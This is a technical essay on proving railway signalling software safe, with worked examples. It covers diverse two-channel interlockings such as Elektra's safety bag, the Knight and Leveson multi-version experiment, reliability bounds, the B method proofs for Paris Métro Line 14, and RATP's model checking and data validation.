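Alcatel Austria gave the two channels of its Elektra interlocking different jobs. The company began developing Elektra in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that it uses two channels of different design for safety and triplicated computers for availability. One channel does the ordinary work of accepting route requests, moving the points and clearing the signals. Its programmers used CHILL, a language from the telephone industry. The other channel is a safety bag, an independent monitor that blocks outputs which break stated safety rules. Its programmers wrote the railway's safety rules in a language for expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules to the facts they receive.

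At the junction, one rule might be that B must not show proceed while a conflicting route is locked. When the working channel makes the half-second mistake and tries to clear B, the safety bag blocks the command because the route from M is still locked. The bag can be much simpler than the working channel because it does not have to work out which train goes first or in which order to move the points. Its programmers also start from a different document, so a mistake in the description of Elektra's route-setting need not appear in the safety rules, whereas Ericsson's two programs applied the same equations.

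### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The failure rates of two programs can be multiplied, like those of two capacitors, only if the programs fail independently of each other. If they did, and each failed dangerously once in 10⁵ hours for one second, the calculation used for SSI's computers would put the pair's dangerous failure rate far below the SIL 4 target.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all had the same specification and worked separately. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 processed the same million inputs. The versions were good by the standards of such experiments. Six of them never failed, and on average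 a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

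By these counts, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while both versions in a randomly chosen pair failed on about 13 in a million. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50. If the versions had failed independently, both would have failed on only about one input in two million, a reduction by a factor of about 1,400.

### The dispute over the experiment

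Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading proponent of running several versions, and from his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests only decided which versions entered the experiment, after the programmers had done their own testing. They also noted that the published failure rates for UCLA's versions were much higher, although they conceded that one of the UCLA experiments may have used unusually hard inputs.

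The critics also relied on a later UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested those programs for independent failure, and that two versions can fail on the same input because of different faults. In their own programs, some coincident failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed these faults and concluded that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to prevent them.

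NASA then sponsored an experiment with 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, it led to the same conclusion about independence. The size of the gain from voting is less certain. Their summary of the NASA results implies that a majority vote among three versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of 30, while Bishop reports an average factor of four. For a later experiment with more thorough acceptance testing, Bishop reports a factor of 13, or 58 when the voting system could also correct errors.

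Powell and colleagues mention a re-analysis of Knight and Leveson's data that found a substantial improvement over a single program. This is consistent with the original result, because a pair of programs can be 50 times better than one and still be far worse than it would be if the two failed independently.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working. But an interlocking can turn its signals red whenever its two programs disagree, so two different wrong answers are not dangerous. Joseph's objection therefore carries more weight for railways than it did in the original dispute, and the figure of 13 in a million overstates how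 often a fail-safe pair would do something unsafe, though the table does not show by how much.

The work involved used to limit such experiments, since writing 27 versions takes roughly 27 times the effort of writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made extra versions easy to produce and that people have begun to experiment with them again. Extra versions are useful to an interlocking supplier only if they fail on different inputs, which again has to be tested.

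### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A theoretical explanation for these results had appeared in 1985, in work by Eckhardt and Lee. They assign each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a version picked at random from all those programmers might write will fail on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both their versions fail on the input x is θ(x)². Averaging this over all the inputs that occur in use gives:

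P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, which is how often both versions would fail together if they failed independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, both versions fail together more often than the product, even if the teams had no contact with each other.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that a version fails with probability 0.01 on each of these and never fails on the rest. The mean difficulty is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, so multiplication gives 10⁻⁸ for a pair. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, because both versions can fail only on the same difficult inputs. If the first version has failed, the input must be difficult, so the second version's chance of failing is 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁴. At the junction, a cancellation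 followed immediately by a new request is probably a difficult input for any programmer.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might have produced. The pair in a particular interlocking may share no faults or a serious one, and the supplier doesn't know which. The formula also assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult. According to Bishop, Littlewood and Miller refined the theory in 1989 to cover teams that use different methods. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are difficult for one team are easy for the other, the probability that both programs fail together is lower than the product of their separate failure probabilities. This supports Elektra's approach of giving the channels different jobs and different kinds of programming language, but it doesn't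 give a value for the covariance.

Programs can also fail together because of the logic they calculate, which Bishop calls error masking. A signal clears only if every condition for it is true, so a program that wrongly takes one condition to be true does no harm while another is false. Suppose that, while the junction's points are unlocked, all the other conditions for clearing M are met a tenth of the time, and each program independently misreports the points as locked one time in a thousand. During that time, each program wrongly clears M with probability 10⁻⁴. Both do so with probability 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, ten times the product of their separate rates. Bishop thinks masking may have made the missile program something of a worst case. Interlocking rules contain many such conditions, so interlocking programs may not be much better.

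Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming that two programs fail independently at very low failure rates. Showing that both fail together less than once in 10⁹ hours takes as long a test as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

Bishop nevertheless considers diverse programs a viable option for interlockings, because interlocking requirements are well established and a different physical means of protection is seldom available as a backup. He warns that diversity gives the most confidence when each program is already unlikely to contain faults.

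### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

A supplier can avoid estimating how strongly the failures of two channels depend on each other if one of the channels may be fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which presumably contains faults, and a channel B that is simple enough to be possibly fault-free. They start with the case in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state. For each demand on the system, they show that:

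P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not fault-free)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. The bound conservatively assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The probability that A fails on a demand can then be multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault, because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand. A difficult sequence of route requests, for example, makes A more likely to fail but does not introduce a fault into B. Variation in difficulty between demands therefore does not invalidate the multiplication, as it does for two ordinary programs.

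If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 90% chance of being fault-free, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The same reasoning works for hourly rates. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour for A from operating experience, at 95% confidence, takes about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, which a thousand interlockings accumulate in three and a half years. With the same safety bag, the bound for the pair is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band. Showing 10⁻⁸ for A alone would take those thousand interlockings 34 years. The supplier has to count every command that the bag blocked as a failure of A, even though no signal showed a wrong aspect.

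This is the most useful result for a supplier with a safety bag, but it depends on A's failure rate and B's chance of being fault-free, which nobody knows exactly. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may depend on each other. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the railway's signalling principles contain a mistake that has misled both teams. If so, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B certainly has a fault; otherwise, neither channel ever fails. On average, A's failure probability is then 10⁻⁴ and B's chance of having a fault is 0.1. The bound averaged over the assessor's uncertainty is 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, which is no better than the figure for A without the safety bag. Multiplying the two averages would again give 10⁻⁵, but that is too low because the channels have their faults in the same 10% of cases.

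*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) looks for conservative ways to handle this uncertainty. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", or nearly fault-free.

### What the result requires of a safety bag

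The bag must always be able to reach a safe state. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* lists this as a condition for the calculation. At the junction, the safe state would be both signals at red and the points locked, and the bag must be able to bring this about without help from the working channel. Every command to a signal or set of points must pass through the bag, including those that maintenance staff enter by hand. If the working channel has another way to reach the points, the bound does not cover that route.

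The rules also have to be complete. Rushby defines perfection as correctness relative to the critical claims in the safety case, not to a specification that may be wrong. A bag that correctly applies nineteen rules still has a fault if safety at the junction needs a twentieth. The bag also cannot make up for false information. If both channels rely on the same train detector and it reports an occupied track as clear, both will let a train in. The same goes for a shared table that lists the wrong set of points for a route.

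The bag must also be small enough for people to examine completely, or a 90% chance that it is fault-free won't be believable. Its size includes everything it depends on, which in a rule-based bag like Elektra's means both the rules and the software that selects and applies them. Designers will want to add functions, such as exceptions that prevent unnecessary stops. But each exception gives the bag another way to let a dangerous command through, so the assessor has to lower the probability they assign to its being fault-free.

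## The B method and Paris Métro Line 14

The software that protects the trains of a whole metro line runs to tens of thousands of lines, too many for people to check by reading, as they can with a small safety bag. RATP, which operates the Paris Métro, wanted a mathematical proof that this software was correct for Line 14. Its supplier used the B method, in which engineers write in mathematical notation what a program must do and then prove, in small steps, that the code does it. Such a proof is the most direct support for a claim that software is fault-free, although it covers only what the engineers managed to express in the notation.

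### SACEM and the dangers that tests missed

RATP came to formal proof through SACEM, its first computerised train protection system. Development began in 1977, and the system entered service in 1989 on the RER A, a suburban line across Paris. The developers followed a rigorous process, used a coded processor to catch hardware errors, and wrote more than 60,000 lines of Modula-2. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that tests on site revealed unsafe behaviour after the software had completed validation.

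A few software experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of B, then built a mathematical model of the finished program. They wrote it in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, without any tools. According to Bonvoisin's slides of the same title, this work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before SACEM entered service. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) says only that there were more than ten.

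Even the lower figure is a poor result for the process and the test campaigns, which had left all these scenarios in a program that was supposed to be ready. The coded processor did not protect against mistakes in the program itself. However, SACEM was not a controlled comparison, and new experts who read the code that closely might have found some of the scenarios without Z.

RATP concluded that it needed proof from the start. In 1993 it paid for the industrial development of Atelier B, the software tool for the B method, and in 1995 it required Matra Transport International to use B for train protection on Line 14, in a project called Météor. In *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, Valancogne (2012) thinks the difficult experience with SACEM explains why railways were the first industry to adopt B.

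The SACEM experts had to work out from finished code what its programmers had intended. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, by contrast, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) describe the main idea of B as proving software while engineers build it, so that errors never get in, rather than testing for them afterwards. They work for ClearSy, which develops Atelier B.

### One rule about track sections

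Météor's software prevents collisions by dividing the track into blocks, each of which only one train may occupy at a time. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how a trackside computer works out which blocks trains occupy or might occupy and gives each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass. The following example is invented and keeps only one rule, that two trains never hold the same section of track.

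A development in B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations. Slightly simplified, the machine for this rule looks like this:

```
MACHINE         Line
VARIABLES       held
INVARIANT       held ⊆ SECTIONS × TRAINS
                ∀ s, t, u · ((s,t) ∈ held ∧ (s,u) ∈ held ⇒ t = u)
INITIALISATION  held := ∅
OPERATIONS
  claim(s, t)   = IF s ∉ dom(held) THEN held := held ∪ {(s,t)} END
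  release(s, t) = held := held − {(s,t)}
```

The variable *held* is a set of pairs, each containing a section and a train that holds it. If train A holds section 4 and train B holds section 5, *held* is {(4, A), (5, B)}. The invariant is a statement that must be true at the start and after every operation. Its second line is the safety rule that if section s is paired with both train t and train u, then t and u are the same train. The set dom(held) contains every section that a train holds, so *claim* gives a section to a train only if the section is free, and otherwise does nothing.

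A proof obligation is a logical formula that must be proved for a design step or program to count as correct. Atelier B generates these formulas from the model. For an operation S and an invariant I, the obligation is:

I ⇒ [S] I

Here [S] I means "I is true after S". The formula therefore requires that if the invariant is true before the operation, it is also true afterwards. For *claim*, the only case that needs work is the one in which the section is free:

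I(held) ∧ s ∉ dom(held) ⇒ I(held ∪ {(s,t)})

To prove this, we consider any two pairs in the new set that have the same section. If both pairs were in the old set, their trains are the same because the invariant was true before. If both are the new pair, their trains are the same. If one pair is old and the other is new, the old pair must contain section s, but *claim* has checked that no train holds s, so this case cannot happen. The obligation for *release* is easier to prove, because removing a pair cannot create a conflict.

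The invariant is also true at the start, when *held* is empty. By induction, it stays true after any number of claims and releases in any order, so the proof covers even a sequence of requests that arises once in 5,000 years. Blanc and Ordioni describe the same two steps, showing that a property is true at the start and that no later step can make it false, as the basis of RATP's later proof tools.

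### An operation that nobody can prove

Suppose a programmer adds an operation that lets a train run on into the next section. The operation checks that the train holds the section behind, but the programmer forgets to check that the next one is free:

```
advance(s, t) = IF (s−1, t) ∈ held THEN held := held ∪ {(s,t)} END
```

This works perfectly in every test with a single train on the line. The proof obligation is:

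I(held) ∧ (s−1, t) ∈ held ⇒ I(held ∪ {(s,t)})

The proof now fails in the mixed case. A train u may already hold section s, and the prover would have to show that u and t are the same train, which does not follow from the hypotheses to the left of the arrow. For example, if A is in section 4 and B is in section 5, *advance*(5, A) produces {(4, A), (5, A), (5, B)}, so both trains hold section 5.

Atelier B leaves such an obligation unproved. The program may be wrong, or the formula may be true and the prover may just need help to find the proof, so an engineer has to look at the case and decide which. Here the engineer would see the two trains, add the condition s ∉ dom(held), and prove the obligation in the same way as for *claim*.

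### From sets to Ada

The next step is refinement, which replaces part of the model with something closer to a program and proves that the new version still does what the old one allowed. A table is more practical for a trackside computer than a set of pairs. Suppose *owner* is a table with one entry per section, containing the number of the train that holds it, or 0 if the section is free. A second invariant, J, links the table to the set. For every section s and every train number t from 1 upwards:

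(s,t) ∈ held ⇔ owner(s) = t

The refined operation is:

```
claim(s, t) = IF owner(s) = 0 THEN owner(s) := t END
```

The proof obligation is to show that the table and the set still agree, as J requires, after both versions of *claim* have run. If owner(s) is 0, then by J no train holds s in the set, so the abstract version also grants the request. The table now contains t for section s, the set contains (s,t), and all other entries are unchanged, so J still holds. If owner(s) is not 0, neither version changes anything, so J still holds.

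An abstract operation may also leave a choice open. For instance, it might allow the system to refuse a free section because the points are not ready. The refined version may then settle the choice in any permitted way. With A for the abstract operation and C for the more concrete one, the general obligation is:

I ∧ J ⇒ [C] ¬[A] ¬J

The double negation means that for every result C can produce, A can produce at least one that agrees with it. Lecomte and colleagues give an example of a specification that leaves such choices open, and recommend keeping the specification abstract and clearly different from the algorithm. If the specification repeated the algorithm, the engineers would prove only that the program agrees with a copy of itself.

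Refinement continues until the model uses only B0, the part of the language that a translator can turn directly into code. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, explains that B0 allows loops and steps in sequence, which specifications do not, and only data types that a computer can store. The refined *claim* is already simple enough, and in Ada it becomes:

```
procedure Claim (S : Section; T : Train) is
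begin
   if Owner (S) = 0 then
      Owner (S) := T;
   end if;
end Claim;
```

The invariant does not appear in the Ada code, and the computer does not check it while trains are running. The engineers have already proved that the model the code is based on cannot violate it.

### How large the Météor proof was

Boulanger and Gallardo count 1,150 B components and about 115,000 lines of B in Météor's safety software. Lecomte gives "over 110,000" lines. The model produced 27,800 proof obligations, and the engineers proved all of them.

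Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports how much of this work people had to do. He was replying on a mailing list to an engineer who thought that formal methods might scale to a few thousand lines. Mentré cites a 2006 paper by Abrial and compares Line 14 with a later project, the shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| End of project | 1998 | 2006 |
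| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Interactive proof work | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

In an interactive proof, an engineer guides the prover through the steps it cannot find by itself. On Line 14, about 2,250 proof obligations needed this guidance, and the prover handled the rest, 92% of all obligations, automatically. Assuming 20 working days a month, the engineers completed about 16 interactive proofs a day.

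These figures don't include the work of writing the model. Mentré also breaks down the effort for train control on the Canarsie line in New York. Engineers there spent 28 person-months turning the requirements into B, and nine each on refinement, interactive proof and functional tests, so about half the effort went into stating what the software should do.

Bonvoisin's slides give a different size for Météor, 150,000 lines of Ada "generated from B". Boulanger and Gallardo report the same total, but they say it consists of the application code and the data. The data describe the line and the trains, for example where the blocks and points are. If the counts of 150,000 and 86,000 are comparable, about 64,000 lines are data, and 86,000 is the better figure for the code that the translator produced from the proved model.

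### What RATP tested as well

Matra dropped the usual tests of each separate part of the program and of how the parts worked together, because the proof replaced these tests. It still ran functional tests, which check whether the finished software does what its specification requires.

RATP also relied on more than the proof. Its policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. Its engineers read the specifications of each safety function, criticised them, and listed properties the function must have. Some of these described situations that must never arise, such as a train's target lying beyond another train. The engineers then built their own model of each function with a different tool, ASA+, and used it to work out the correct result for every test. They ran the tests on the real equipment, connected to a simulator of the trains and track.

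In the end RATP had 23 models and had run more than 5,000 tests. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, counted across three versions in three applications. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

The 400 criticisms are the more important figure for judging the proof. They concern the documents from which Matra wrote its B model, so an error that RATP missed there could have ended up in the invariants. The engineers would then have correctly proved that the program satisfied invariants that were themselves wrong.

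### The claim that no bug was found

Météor is famous for the reported absence of bugs after its software was proved. Lecomte states that nobody detected any during functional validation, integration validation, on-site tests, or operation of the line since October 1998. In 2007 the safety-critical software was still in version 1.0. Lecomte and colleagues repeated the claim in 2020. Bonvoisin, writing for RATP in 2016, says that the software "has never needed any modification" since it entered service.

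ClearSy and RATP both have an interest in the method's success, because ClearSy develops the tool and RATP paid for it and imposed it on the supplier. RATP's statement is better evidence, because RATP ran the trains and would have had to deal with any failure. But it is narrower than ClearSy's, since it covers the years in service and not the tests before them. An operator can also sometimes work around a known fault by changing its operating rules instead of the software.

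Line 14 reached Saint-Lazare in 2003, and in 2007 Lecomte reported that the software was still in version 1.0. Matra had separated the code from the data, so such an extension could require only new data for the same program.

The 110 anomalies are harder to reconcile with the claim. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how much of the proof was complete when the anomalies were found. Some may have been in early versions that Matra had not finished proving. Others may have come from specifications that the code implemented correctly, and whether those contradict the claim depends on what counts as a bug. Lecomte describes another B program, a controller for platform doors, as "error free (against its specification)". If "bug" has the same meaning for Météor, a program that correctly implements a dangerous specification is still free of bugs.

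The claim is credible in this narrow sense, and is what one would expect if the proofs were sound. It does not establish that RATP's tests found nothing wrong with the proved software. RATP's Claude Hennebert said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", which fits the record better. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes the remark.

### The software since 2024

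Météor's original software no longer runs Line 14. Siemens Mobility (2024), the successor to Matra Transport International, announced that it had replaced the 26-year-old system with its newer Trainguard MT. The new system entered passenger service on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. The extensions to Saint-Denis Pleyel and Orly airport followed in June. RATP Group also lists replacing the line's automatic driving system among its projects for 2024.

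Two days after Siemens Mobility's announcement, CLEARSY wrote that the train control software, "initially developed using the B formal method", continued to guarantee the line's safety. This cannot be true of the 1998 program, but CLEARSY may mean a successor that Siemens also developed in B. That would not be surprising, since Lecomte and colleagues report that Siemens reuses its B models for new metros. In a 2019 chart by Blanc and Ordioni, Line 14 seems to have 500,000 lines of B, more than four times as many as Météor, and this may already be the new software. But Siemens Mobility does not name the development method in its announcement or its history of the line.

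The original software's service record therefore ends after about 25 years. Even if the new program was developed in B, it has its own specification and proofs, so an assessor cannot simply credit it with Météor's years of service.

### What lay outside the proof

The track section example has a dangerous gap, although every obligation in it is provable. *Release* removes a train from a section whenever another part of the program calls it. Suppose it is called when the front of train A leaves section 4, while the last two coaches are still inside. The invariant remains true, because removing a pair cannot create a conflict. Train B then claims section 4, which the model records as free, and runs into the back of A. The proof covers only the pairs in *held*, and the specification does not require them to match the positions of real trains.

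The half-second mistake at the junction could survive in the same way. Even if the engineers prove that the program never commands M and B to show proceed at the same time, B may still clear while M's signal is changing back to red. The proof excludes this only if the engineers think to write the invariant about the aspect that M actually shows. A proof alone therefore cannot justify a higher probability that software is fault-free than the assessor's confidence in the specification.

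An invariant also does not guarantee that trains will run. An operation that refuses every claim satisfies the rule about track sections, because trains cannot share a section if none is ever granted one. The proof in the example does not cover timing either. Météor's computers work in repeated cycles, and a correct command to stop is useless if it arrives too late. Engineers have to test that trains can run and that commands arrive on time, unless they can state and prove these properties too.

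The prover could be wrong as well. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that ClearSy did not use formal methods to develop Atelier B. Engineers can also add mathematical rules to help the prover. In a typical on-board system with 23,000 obligations, they added 3,000 rules and had to prove about 450 by hand. A false rule might let the prover accept a false obligation. Mistakes in the prover are probably one of the smaller risks, because they do harm only if they hide a mistake in the program.

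A mistake in the translator has a more direct effect, since it can turn a correct model into faulty Ada. Lecomte says that suppliers do not test the separate parts of a program when a qualified translator has generated the code. Only the functional tests would then be likely to reveal the mistake. The compiler, which turns Ada into machine instructions, could also introduce errors. In *Météor*, Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) report that Matra combined B with the vital coded processor. The processor's check codes can also catch some compiler errors if the expected codes come from the Ada text and not from the compiled program, but they cannot show that the Ada text matches the B model.

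Much of a train's software is not proved. The typical on-board system that Lecomte and colleagues describe contains a B model and 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not safety-critical. Leaving this code unproved is reasonable as long as the engineers have classified the functions correctly and the handwritten code cannot interfere with the proved part. The safety case has to support both claims.

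Finally, Matra's engineers proved the program only for lines whose track data satisfied a list of stated conditions, so someone had to check that the data for Line 14 did. RATP's engineers worked backwards from the generated data to the original description of the line and compared the two. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this step alone identified "a great many errors". If one of them had remained, the program could have protected the wrong piece of track even though every proof still held. Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered by 2016, but wrote that this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

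## Proving interlockings, configuration data and whole systems

The proof for Line 14 did not cover the interlockings, the line data, or whether trains, signals and computers together prevent collisions. RATP has since extended formal proof to all three, but had to change the method each time.

### Why RATP did not use B for interlockings

RATP began replacing its interlockings in 2001 because they were ageing and the manufacture of their relays was under threat. It tried to model the principles of interlocking in B and found the approach not fully adequate. According to Bonvoisin, this was because the language was too far from what signalling engineers normally know and no supplier developed computerised interlockings in it. The unfamiliar language affects safety as well as convenience, because signalling engineers are the people most likely to notice that a safety rule lacks a condition,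 and they can't do that in a notation they don't read.

RATP could not make its suppliers adopt B. In the early 2000s only Alstom and Siemens used it, and European procurement law required fair competition. RATP therefore asked in its tenders for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity". Blanc and Ordioni report that RATP had to remove even this clause. EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods for SIL 4 but also accepted processes that relied entirely on testing.

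RATP decided to prove programs that suppliers had written using their own methods. Thales described the logic of its PMI interlocking with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as the system changes state. RATP and Thales worked with Prover Technology, a Swedish toolmaker, on model checking, in which a tool automatically determines whether a model of a system can ever violate a stated property. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that RATP first tried the resulting tool, Prover Certifier, alongside ordinary tests on Line 3bis in 2009, and then used it for interlockings on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

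### One program and many stations

A computerised interlocking usually consists of a generic program and data for one location. In many systems the data takes the form of an interlocking table, which lists what each route requires. A much reduced table for the junction would be:

| Route from | Points | Conflicts with the route from |
|---|---|---|
| M | Main-line position | B |
| B | Branch position | M |

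If an engineer leaves out the last entry, a faultless program may accept a route from B while M's route is still set. A proof of the generic program alone would not reveal the missing entry. Engineers therefore check the program together with the data for each location, which can expose errors in either.

Writing the safety properties by hand for every station would take too long. Rail Engineer describes how Prover Technology's tools start from a library of generic requirements for a railway and generate the safety requirements for a particular location. For the junction, they might include:

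- ¬(M = proceed ∧ B = proceed)
- M = proceed ⇒ the points are locked in the main-line position
- a train is on the points ⇒ the commanded position stays the same in the next cycle

The third is the example that SYSTRA's *SafeCap* uses to explain its own verification tool.

The source of the generated requirements affects which errors a proof can catch. According to ter Beek and colleagues, tools can derive detailed rules from the interlocking table, and general rules against collisions and derailments from the track layout. If the table omits a conflict between two routes, the rules generated from it will too, and the proof will succeed. A rule generated from the layout would catch the omission, because both routes run over the same points.

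### Searching for an unsafe state

The state of an interlocking consists of the values of all its stored variables. In each cycle, the program reads its inputs and moves to a new state. Each added true-or-false variable doubles the number of possible combinations, so 300 variables give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This growth limited early model checkers to small track layouts.

Later tools hand the problem to a SAT solver. This is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. To look for an unsafe state after k cycles, the tool builds the formula:

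Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Safe(sₖ)

Start(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and Step(s₀, s₁) means that some combination of inputs takes the program from s₀ to s₁. Any solution is a complete scenario for an accident. For the half-second mistake, the solution would list the requests and signal aspects in each cycle, up to the cycle in which B clears while M still shows proceed. This sequence almost never happens in service, but its rarity doesn't affect whether the solver finds it.

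The model also has to describe the surroundings, such as how long a signal takes to change and the fact that trains cannot jump over a section of track. An assumption that is too favourable will hide a hazard. If the engineers assume that signallers never give two commands within a second, the formula has no solution and the tool reports no danger.

Even with sound assumptions, a search that finds no violation in the first 50 cycles does not rule out one in the 51st. The tool must use induction to cover all cycles.

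### Induction over several cycles

Suppose M shows proceed, and the program records the route from B as in one of three stages. The program never locks a route from B while M shows proceed, but once a route is locked, the program clears the signal in the next cycle.

| Stage of the route from B | Signal B | Stage in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (initial state) | Red | Idle |
| Locked | Red | Clear |
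| Clear | Proceed | Clear |

The safety property is that B stays red. It holds at the start, so plain induction next requires showing that every safe state leads to a safe state. Locked does not, because B is red in that stage but shows proceed one cycle later. The induction fails even though the program is safe. The program starts in Idle and never leaves, so it never reaches Locked, but the induction step covers every state in which B is red, reachable or not.

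The engineer can solve the problem by proving a stronger invariant, that the stage is always Idle. This is true at the start and remains true because Idle leads only to Idle. B is red in Idle, so the safety property follows.

Finding such an invariant for a whole station is hard, and k-induction often makes it unnecessary. Instead of one safe state, the induction step assumes k safe states in a row:

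Safe(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ Safe(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Safe(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ Safe(sₖ)

The tool must also show that the first k states are safe. In the example, k = 2 is enough. The only possible pair of consecutive safe states is Idle followed by Idle, because no state leads to Locked and Locked leads directly to Clear. The next state is also Idle, so the proof succeeds.

But if the program could wait in Locked until the points had finished moving, it could stay there for any number of cycles before going to Clear, and the step would fail for every k. The engineer would then need the stronger invariant, or a tool that checks only sequences in which no state repeats. As with an unproved obligation in Atelier B, someone has to work out whether the failed step points to a real danger or only to a state that cannot occur.

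### RATP's proofs of finished code

Since 2010 RATP has also done such proofs itself, using a method called PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model). A translator turns the supplier's finished software into a formal model. The software can be Petri nets, C or Ada source code, or models in SCADE, a graphical language for control software. RATP's engineers add the safety requirements and assumptions about the software's environment, and a tool tries to prove the requirements by combining SAT solving with k-induction. The supplier does not have to change its code or methods and can continue its own tests at the same time. PERF can also prove that generated code is equivalent to the model it came from, which guards against errors in that translation.

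Bonvoisin reports that RATP used PERF on the on-board controller of Line 5 and the train control system of Line 13, and each time found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, early enough to fix them before the systems entered service. He does not say how many bugs there were or how serious they were, and RATP has an interest in the success of its own method. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence about what conventional validation misses. The rule that gave a probability of 0.9 after eight fault-free products out of eight gives only 0.25 after none out of two. Two projects are a very small sample, but they do not support an assessor who wants to assume a high probability of fault-freeness from validation alone.

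According to Bonvoisin, the first use of proof on a project costs about as much as conventional validation, largely because RATP has to adapt its tools to the supplier's way of working. Checking a later version of the software costs much less. Replacing validation tests with proof reduced the overall validation workload by roughly 25%.

PERF and B both depend on engineers writing down the right properties, but a B development also proves that the code follows the rest of its formal specification.

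### Checking the data

RATP had written separate programs to check the data for SACEM and Line 14, and both proved difficult to maintain. OVADO, which RATP redesigned in 2009 as a general tool, keeps the rules separate from the program that checks them. Engineers write each rule in the language of B, for example that every track section must end where the next one begins:

∀ s · (s ∈ SECTIONS ∧ s ≠ last ⇒ end(s) = start(next(s)))

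The tool then evaluates the rule for the line's data. Because the data is finite and does not change while trains run, the tool can check every section without induction. OVADO also checks whether the supplier's software has correctly converted the original spreadsheets into the binary data that the computers load. By 2016 RATP had used it for Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

Siemens built a similar tool on ProB, a model checker for B. In a first trial with deliberately corrupted data, engineers expected the tool to find three errors, and it found four. Ter Beek and colleagues mention at least one real defect that manual review had missed, presumably the fourth error. They consider this kind of data validation to be standard practice now in railway projects worldwide. Some projects repeat the check with a second, independent tool.

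However, data can obey every rule and still be wrong about the track. If a surveyor records the boundary between two sections 20 metres from its true position, the data still shows one section ending where the next begins. Only a comparison with the real railway will reveal the mistake.

### Proving that trains do not collide

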